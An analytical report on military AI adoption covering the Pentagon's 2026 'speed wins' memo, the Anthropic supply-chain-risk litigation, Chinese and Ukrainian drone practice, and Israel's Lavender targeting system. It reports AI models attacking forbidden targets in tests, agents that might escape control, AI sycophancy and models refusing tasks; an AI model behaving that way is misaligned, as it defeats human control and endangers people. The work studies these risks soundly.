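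The Pentagon has meanwhile changed its thinking about targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished doctrine from April 2026 that covers future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. This resembles the Patriot missile system's automatic mode. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", which would raise serious moral and legal problems and need clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide those guidelines. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may accurately describe current practice, since the doctrine was discussing the future.

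### "Speed wins"

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy is a six-page memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth doesn't define alignment. On a narrow reading, he uses the word as AI researchers do and is telling the armed forces to accept systems that may not pursue what their operators intend. On a broad reading, he means any poor fit between a new system and the organisation around it, including mismatched policies and offices that haven't agreed on a plan. The memo gives the broad reading some support, because elsewhere Hegseth uses the word about documents, such as when he wants existing AI policy to align with his instructions. But this sentence is about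 the risks of fielding AI quickly, and the companies that sell the models use the word in the narrow sense. The narrow reading is probably right, though one undefined phrase is weak evidence of what a government believes.

If so, Hegseth has decided in advance how *c* compares with *d* × *L*. He assumes that the department's losses from being slow outweigh the harm that better alignment would prevent, but he estimates neither. He also doesn't distinguish between failures that spoil one mission and failures that could start a war. An officer who wants to delay a system because it might misbehave must now argue against the secretary's general rule.

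The memo's incentives may matter more than this sentence. Leaders of its main projects must show progress every month, including figures on how fast they deploy. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. There is no matching count of failures or near misses. An officer who spends a month fixing a rare fault will therefore report slower deployment, and may have no figure that shows the benefit.

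Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Testers would have to run about 1,000 realistic trials a day for all 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the one-in-ten-thousand fault from the earlier example. Hegseth writes that the models are getting more robust as well as smarter. That is a fair reason not to keep old ones too long, but in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these models will do office work, where a mistake is easier to fix. But if the department puts one in an autonomous weapon, it will have difficulty doing the directive's repeat tests properly on the same schedule.

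The board that can waive requirements meets monthly, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees it. The board cannot waive requirements set by statute, but Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute. It is unclear whether the board is senior enough to waive a directive signed by a deputy secretary, but it can refer the matter to more senior officials for a quick decision. Hegseth also calls for an end to "blockers", though his wording leaves unclear whether he wants to remove obstacles to testing or considers testing an obstacle. His list of blockers ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he considers testing an obstacle.

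The memo eliminated few of the department's stated AI policies. It mainly weakened adoption in the most demanding sense, which is keeping a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient.

### Fewer testers

By then Hegseth had cut back the office best placed to object, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major weapons and report the results to both Congress and the Pentagon. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

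The armed services run the tests themselves, so testing continued. But fewer people outside each programme can now check whether its tests were realistic, and SUBSAFE's record suggests that these outsiders are valuable. The cut also shows that a safeguard can weaken even when the law requires it. The waiver board can't abolish the office or the legal requirement for operational tests of major weapons, but the secretary can leave the office with too few people to examine every programme closely.

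A new US military command may soon run its own tests of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for its scattered drone efforts to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the officials in charge suggest that the secretary could delegate powers he already has. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. Drone operators know better than most people what a drone has to survive, so their tests could be good. But the command responsible for fielding drones quickly would also be judging whether they were ready.

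### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" terms led to a public fight between the department and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

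In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The first argument appealed to the department's self-interest, since unreliable weapons would harm it as well as bystanders, while the surveillance limit protected other people.

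Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree by 27 February to supply Claude without the limits, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation.

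Anthropic sued under two statutes, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in this case covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, whereas the one in the California case requires an adversary. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able"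 to enforce its restrictions through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The two courts' accounts of Anthropic's power seem contradictory because they concern different moments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

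The designation that the appeals court upheld is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

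The government's position is partly reasonable. A commander needs to know whether a system will fire, and from the commander's point of view, a model that refuses unexpectedly is out of control. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, a question that should be settled before an operation begins. But Anthropic was also giving the department useful information about Claude. If Claude really isn't reliable enough to choose targets, the armed forces will suffer no matter who has the right to decide how it is used.

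Even under the department's terms, Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests and probably senior review before Claude could control a weapon. But the department can waive its own directive, while it needs a supplier's consent to change a contract. The department had accepted a safeguard, used the product under it for almost a year, and then dropped the supplier for insisting on it.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by seventeen former officials who think the ruling will discourage developers from building safeguards at all. The ruling could also discourage a company from putting doubts about its model in writing to a customer that could treat them as defiance.

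### The alignment work that comes with a commercial model

A military that buys a commercial model also gets whatever alignment training its developer has done. The developer has already paid for this work because ordinary customers want a model that does what they ask. For the military, *c* is therefore close to zero, and it may get more alignment work than it would have requested.

But not all of a developer's protections reach the military version. On commercial Claude, Anthropic combines training with a usage policy and safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores but can't affect the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This arrangement suits a unit that attacks networks, but it means the unit must review the scores itself.

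The training may also be a poor fit for military work. Developers have tested their models mostly on civilian tasks, and an agent that behaves well while fixing a company's software may not do so inside an enemy's radar network. Developers also use much the same methods to train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so a military that wants a model to obey without refusing has to ask for a different version. The appeals court has now given the Pentagon a strong bargaining position in that negotiation. In the meantime, buying a commercial model puts a safeguard into a system in service, which most policies do not do.

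### Steerable and controllable

In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, and his administration issued a framework with it. The framework banned some uses of AI. For other uses, classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and provide human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps in writing.

NSPM-11 revoked Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this removed important protections. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

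However, the same document requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is very close to alignment in the narrow sense. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. So five months after Hegseth told his department to tolerate imperfect alignment, the president told it to require something much like alignment.

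This is the best recent American evidence for the self-interest argument. Trump wants "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", and all four qualities would help the United States use its weapons as it intends. He also ordered agencies to prioritise research on them, plan a test range and write standard testing methods within 120 days. The research and the range depend on funding from Congress, and some of the testing methods may be classified. So far, this is a stated policy with perhaps some funding. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the requirements into contract terms, which would bring them closer to actual weapons.

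Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A government has good reason to want this in a war, but it means the armed forces would have to notice a fault in a model and act on it themselves. For ordinary customers, the company can withdraw a faulty model within hours.

### Congress and the White House Accord

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. Recent defence authorisation acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields. The act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. The waiver board can't remove these duties because they are in statute. They make it more embarrassing to drop a safeguard quietly, but members of Congress who learn of a waiver still have to persuade someone to reverse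 it.

The 2026 act also told the department to set up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on the most advanced systems, including their risks and how to keep humans in charge. Such bodies can be useful, but their creation is little evidence of whether drones have safety controls built in.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from defence work. The promises cover how companies run themselves, so they could help the armed forces only indirectly,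 by making the models they buy safer. No court can enforce the accord, and it is adoption only in the weakest sense until auditors identify problems and companies act on them.

### Where the Pentagon is more careful

The Pentagon is most cautious about nuclear command. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework had a similar rule, which was presumably dropped with the rest of the framework, but by then Congress had written the principle into a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025. In 2024, the United States and China also affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

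Keeping humans in charge of this decision sacrifices little, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, because American submarines can retaliate even if the president takes time to decide. The promise also allows AI to influence the decision. Software can analyse warning data and draft options for a president who has only minutes to read them, and a human who depends on its summary may have only the limited kind of control that Patriot's crews had.

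The Pentagon has also become stricter about AI that writes software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to functions critical for safety or security. The instruction came eight months after the "speed wins" memo, so the memo did not stop the department from adding safeguards. The new safeguard takes up developers' time but places no burden on units in combat, the same pattern as the nuclear safeguards.

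Some of the department's research addresses the harder problem of whether a system will behave as expected in battle. DARPA, its agency for long-term research, runs a programme called SABER that is building a team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does. Another programme, AI Quantified, aims to develop mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. If it succeeds, testers would no longer have to rely on thousands of trials to find a rare fault. Funding this work is a form of adoption, but the results won't protect anyone until officers write them into the requirements for particular weapons and give testers time to use them.

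## China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel: what is known of their practice

The American record is unusually open. Hegseth's memo, the directive his officials might waive and the court rulings on Anthropic are all public. Researchers who study China, Russia, Ukraine or Israel have much less evidence, and different kinds of it bear on different stages of adoption.

Military newspapers and official statements show what leaders allow people to say in public. Procurement notices are better evidence because they show what an armed force wants to buy, but they don't show whether anything arrived or worked. Wreckage can reveal what is inside a fielded weapon, though the people describing it are usually the enemy. The best evidence of what crews do under pressure is often a leak from a few anonymous people who had their own reasons for talking. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a military with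 a secret safety programme looks the same from outside as one with none.

### What Chinese officers write about control

In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that humans must control all weapon systems that use AI, to avoid "technological runaway". According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about American demands on AI companies and American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. His statement was therefore partly a criticism of the United States, and it did not commit China's own forces to anything specific.

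The newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has also said for years that the final decision, or responsibility for it, stays with a human commander. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles that said so explicitly in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles mentioning AI rose 2.6-fold over the same period. Lim used keyword searches, so the counts measure how often writers used certain phrases. Because the newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, its articles are good evidence of the official position but not of what officers believe.

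The usual reason these articles give is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. This is a rule about blame. An officer can be fully responsible for a weapon he has no practical way to stop, and Patriot crews were likewise responsible for their missiles.

Some Chinese specialists have written about control in the technical sense. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. These specialists worried that people might not be able to predict, explain or fully control AI systems, and that such systems could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a war. Several of these dangers threaten the state that deploys the system, and the specialists added that soldiers would not use a weapon they didn't trust. An article in Lawfare quotes PLA-affiliated experts who feared that autonomous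 systems could push both sides towards "infinite escalation" in a crisis.

A later study found much less of this. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, a US research organisation. Most were about finding and hitting targets faster. The articles did discuss problems, including scarce data, poorly trained users, backdoors and software that generates false information, but contained little about AI acting outside human control.

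The two studies searched different material, so their findings don't necessarily show that the PLA stopped worrying as the technology improved. Bresnick's search terms included "strategic stability" and "nuclear weapons", which would turn up authors who think about disasters, and he then focused on articles about obstacles. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals. They also note that the PLA may discuss sensitive risks in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. The vocabulary may be unsettled too, since Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing.

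The most striking exception is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article in the PLA's newspaper from January 2025. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human intelligence. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. He and Rong Ming cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and they ask whether people could control a powerful AGI. They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" to human values.

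So at least two well-placed Chinese officers or academics understood the danger, and an official editor let them describe it to the troops. But the article's English translator found no follow-up. PLA writers moved on to more practical matters, such as buying systems and connecting them to each other.

### Whether China tests what it builds

Many writers in Bresnick's sample complained that Chinese testing was expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacked standards for judging the results. China has little combat data because it hasn't fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises are less demanding than real combat. Experts at a naval academy in Dalian wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Others proposed remedies, such as standard test data for AI-enabled missiles and tests of every component before engineers combine them into a larger system.

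In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, published two standards, *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* and *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. The second distinguishes types of system and levels of testing. These standards go further than a spokesman's promise because an officer writing a contract can cite them. But Chinese standards of this type are voluntary, so they bind a manufacturer only if a contract or regulation requires them, and there is no public sign that PLA weapon contracts do.

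Procurement notices show some of what the PLA asks of its suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. At least one request for face-recognition cameras required a false-capture rate below one in ten million, and another sought AI tools for finding backdoors in networks. These requirements protect the PLA itself by keeping intruders out of its bases and computers. The PLA also requested software to find and track targets in every domain of war, but Probasco and colleagues describe no comparable limit on how often that software may misidentify a target.

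That contrast is suggestive, though a cautious buyer might put such limits in a classified contract. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most were small and had deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes. A short deadline for a prototype is no evidence that the PLA will skip tests before using the system in war.

According to the South China Morning Post, researchers at China's National Defence University built an AI commander with supreme authority over all PLA branches in computer war games, but strictly confined it to a laboratory. This is one case of containment, but an experimental commander would probably start in a laboratory anyway, so it shows only that the PLA wasn't ready to use it elsewhere.

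Soldiers also have to know how to use new weapons. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a writer in the PLA's newspaper warned that some units had little trust in their new unmanned and intelligent systems and coordinated badly with them. The writer's stated worry was defeat in war, which is a sound, selfish reason for better training. Hawley gave the US Army much the same reason for decades.

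### Loyalty and catching up

Wang and colleagues found no article in their sample devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", even though the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and keeping it loyal is one of the Party's oldest concerns. That concern might be expected to make Chinese leaders especially wary of AI that could disobey, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may simply assume its AI will be politically reliable.

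Leaders may even see AI as a way to rely less on people they don't trust. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* argues that continued corruption among senior officers could lead China's military, the PLA, to seek AI command systems to protect against disloyalty. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has doubts about his officers, and by the end of January 2026 he had removed or put under investigation five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA also hopes decision software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

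For the Party, political control means control over officers, and a machine that follows orders from the top could increase that control. But a leader who thinks mainly about disloyal generals may not ask whether anyone has made the machine itself controllable.

The other motive is rivalry with the United States. Most of the experts in Bresnick's sample thought China was behind, and many saw AI as a rare chance to overtake. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' race model, in which the side that is behind deploys a technology before understanding it well. But wanting to win also gives China a reason to avoid weapons that fail, as many of Bresnick's experts said.

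The two motives conflict most over who decides. A Party that fears its own army wants important decisions to come from the top, but weapons that act without waiting for permission have an advantage in a fast war. Some of the writers Bresnick studied wanted more autonomous drones because an enemy could jam their radio links, while others wanted better links. Rong and Hu describe the most extreme form of this dilemma, in which a country's weapons deter enemies much less if it won't let AGI fire them, but machines decide who lives if it does.

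Political control may also make the AI less reliable. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that decision software will then learn from the false reports. The Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, evidently knows about the exaggeration, since its new disciplinary rules warn against fabricated training results. The newspaper ran about 340 articles on data for AI between 2018 and mid-2026, and Lim found none that connected bad data with the purges. Writers may have noticed the connection but left it out, because making it would mean blaming Xi.

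Lim's argument is an inference, because outsiders can't inspect the data. It is also weaker for systems that learn from radar, sonar or cameras, because officers' career worries don't distort sensor readings. But it identifies a difficulty for the self-interest argument. A government can want controllable AI and still punish people for the honest reports of failure that engineers need to build it. The newspaper has separately warned about AI that agrees with its users' mistakes (Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*), which would make the problem worse where officers are already afraid to report failure.

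### How jamming makes autonomy attractive

Chinese authors worry about jamming in a future war. In Ukraine it happens every day, and it has done more than any doctrine to put target-tracking software into weapons. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A pilot wearing video goggles steers a small explosive drone by radio, and the drone sends back pictures.
2. The enemy puts a jammer on or near the target, which transmits noise on the same frequencies.
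3. The drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, so the pilot's signal gets weaker as the noise gets stronger.
4. The picture breaks up, often in the last few hundred metres, and the drone misses. Hills and buildings can have the same effect when it dives.
5. To prevent this, engineers add a small computer. The pilot marks the target while the link still works, and the software steers the drone into it.
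6. A drone with a camera and a computer can also run software that looks for targets itself, so the next step towards autonomy is fairly cheap.

The third step matters most because signal strength falls with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and has a transmitter as powerful as the jammer at the target. In open air, when the drone is one kilometre from the target, the noise reaching it is 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Good antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but they have to overcome a disadvantage that grows rapidly as the drone approaches the target.

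Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Other figures for drones without it are higher than 10–20 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 20–40 percent of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who volunteered in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote that 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target.

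The improvement is probably large, but its size is uncertain because these people counted different things in different places and nobody has published a controlled comparison. If each attempt were independent, a unit that wanted a 95 percent chance of at least one hit would need 19 drones at a hit rate of 15 percent, six at 43 percent and three at 75 percent. An army short of drones and pilots will find that reduction hard to turn down.

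### Which human checks remain

The higher hit rates come mostly from the fifth step, in which a person still picks the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, sells a module that takes over for the last stretch of flight after the pilot has locked onto a target. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at their bases in Russia with drones it had smuggled in by truck. It later described something similar, saying that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the attack along routes planners had set in advance.

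Reports of drones that select their own targets are fewer and harder to check. In 2023 the makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* that it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own, and published details of its onboard computer. The first claim comes from a company that sells the drone, and the second from a government at war with Russia. The details of the computer show that the V2U could run such software, but not how often Russian units let it select targets. Wang and colleagues wrote that, as of March 2026, pilots still flew most drones in the war by hand.

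Even with the modest version, nobody can call off the attack once the software has taken over and the link has gone. A pilot with a working link can turn the drone away at the last moment if a child runs into view or a soldier tries to surrender. Jamming removes that check with or without the software, though, and a drone that loses its pilot without such software may crash into anything.

Russia and Ukraine have also countered jamming without autonomy. In 2024 Russian units began to use large numbers of drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, and Ukraine soon did the same. Jammers can't block the fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. Both armies accepted the extra weight, the limited range and a fibre that can snag or break because the drones hit their targets. Human control was a by-product, and neither government had to value it for its own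 sake.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies also have a selfish reason to hesitate over drones that choose their own targets. They use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, so software trained to recognise a T-72 may not distinguish a Russian one from a Ukrainian one. An army is least likely to hit its own vehicles if it uses such drones well behind enemy lines, where it has none, so this reason for caution does not protect civilians there.

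Russia appears to have lost control of a large drone at least once. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70, an experimental Russian combat drone, over eastern Ukraine. The most likely explanation is that its operators had lost contact with it and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, though the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held land. Sending a pilot to shoot down a drone can work as a last resort for one large aircraft, but not for a thousand small ones.

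Human control of drones did not prevent attacks on civilians in the southern region of Kherson. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians there, killing almost 150 people, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on video, and their drones did what they wanted, as the commander's weapons did in the earlier hospital example.

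### Lavender

The best-known evidence about Israel comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who leaked it in interviews with the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published his investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. The officers described a system called Lavender, which used surveillance data to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

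According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to use the list without examining the information behind each name. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another tool reported when the person had gone home, where the army often bombed him. The army allegedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

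The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Both the military and the officers describe a system that brought together intelligence about individuals, but they disagree about whether it identified militants and how much checking followed. The military could have required independent verification even if officers spent only twenty seconds on it, but its claim that it didn't use AI to identify militants contradicts the officers' account.

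If the 10 percent figure was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them. The officers also said that the system mistook police, rescue workers and others with similar communication patterns for militants, and that its training data included some employees of Gaza's security ministry whom one officer did not consider militants. So part of the problem may have been that the system was given a badly chosen goal.

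Checking each name for only twenty seconds saved time, but not an enormous amount. At that rate, 37,000 names take about 206 hours of work. Fifty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about three weeks, or an hour on each and finished in a little over four months. The army wanted thousands of targets at once, so four months would have seemed very long, but three weeks might have been bearable. A ten-minute check would still have missed many mistakes.

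Later reporting supports parts of the story. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, citing interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, many more than was usual in earlier campaigns. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted some 53,000 deaths. By those figures, named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. Israel disputed the figures, and some fighters were surely missing from the database. The figures also cover deaths from every kind of attack, so they can't confirm Lavender's error rate. No independent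 investigator has published an audit of Lavender's list.

According to the officers, the army tested the system, measured an error rate, judged it acceptable and went ahead. No army would accept a targeting tool that pointed at its own soldiers one time in ten. When Israeli troops mistakenly killed three Israeli hostages in December 2023, the army said at once that the shooting had broken its rules of engagement. Those rules hadn't prevented the error, but the army treated it as a failure.

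### Whose safeguards went first

In Israel, war weakened the safeguards that protected people outside its own forces. Reviews became shorter, if the officers are right, and the limits on civilian deaths became looser. The pattern in Ukraine is less clear. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both adopted software that removes the pilot's last chance to stop a strike, which mostly affects people near the target, but they also adopted fibre-optic drones, which restore that chance. Neither army seems to have given up a safeguard that protected its own troops and did not hinder it in battle.

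Some caution is needed because the evidence is lopsided. Journalists, the UN and human rights groups investigate civilian deaths, while armies investigate their own accidents and usually keep the results secret. If Russia or Israel had dropped a check that protected its own forces, outsiders might well not know. China has not had to make these choices in a war, so its promises of human control are untested, as Poland's promise not to use landmines was until Russia invaded Ukraine.

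None of the four governments has publicly shown that it has fitted a military system with a safeguard against losing control of advanced AI. China has come closest in its statements, and it showed some interest in control devices in the 1990s, when it sought American help with nuclear locks. Its voluntary standards could eventually lead to a requirement for a tested shutdown mechanism. Russia, Ukraine and Israel have said less, and until recently they had less reason to, since neither a tracking module on a small drone nor a list of names can copy itself to another computer.

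That excuse is becoming weaker as armed forces adopt large language models. The PLA's procurement requests already include systems that coordinate several large models, and one that controls more than 80 aircraft at once. In March 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Israel's main electronic intelligence unit had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. A model that only answers questions is fairly easy to contain. Control will be harder when one of these governments connects such a model to weapons or enemy networks and has to decide how much it may do without human approval.

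## Whether rivals can share safety techniques or agree on limits

A government that wants its own weapons under control has a similar reason to want its rival's under control, but helping the rival means giving an enemy something useful. In the 1960s, during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, the United States deliberately told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it refused China's requests for help with similar locks, although an unauthorised Chinese launch could have hit an American city.

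### Why a government might help its enemy

A government can be harmed if a rival loses control of a weapon, but it cannot add safeguards to that weapon itself. This is why Danzig wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems. The United States faced this danger in October 1962, when Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear warheads and, as far as historians know, no coded locks to stop officers there from using them without authorization. American leaders did not learn about most of those warheads until thirty years later.

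One of several drawbacks to helping a rival is that it may use more weapons once they are safer. Suppose a rival runs one cyber-attack agent, which has a 5 percent chance each year of escaping and damaging the helping government's networks, and a shared safeguard cuts that chance to 1 percent. If the rival still runs one agent, the government is much safer. If the rival is so reassured that it runs ten, and they fail independently, the yearly chance of at least one escape rises to 9.6 percent. Sharing the safeguard lowers the government's risk only if the rival runs five agents or fewer.

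Engineers may also have to reveal how their own weapons work. An explanation of why a lock resists tampering can include many details of the circuits behind it, which a rival could study for weaknesses.

Sharing safety techniques is also politically risky. A president who helps a rival keep its warheads secure can expect opponents to say that he helped the enemy's nuclear programme, and he will struggle to show that his help prevented any accidents.

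### Four decisions about nuclear locks

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four American decisions on whether to share nuclear safety and security technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wanted to know why the United States has shared it in some cases but not others, when a nuclear accident anywhere is bad for everyone.

In the first case, from 1961 to 1963, the Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to know about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks the United States was buying for its weapons in Europe. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed them at an arms-control symposium in Michigan. He explained the idea of the lock but shared no blueprints. A competent Soviet engineer who heard that a coded switch could block the arming circuit would know roughly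 what to build.

In the second case, from 1990 to 1999, the United States withheld more complex devices from China. By then a modern lock was built deep into the weapon and worked together with the parts that prevent accidental detonation. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began technical exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these dealt with subjects such as guarding nuclear material. The exchanges collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

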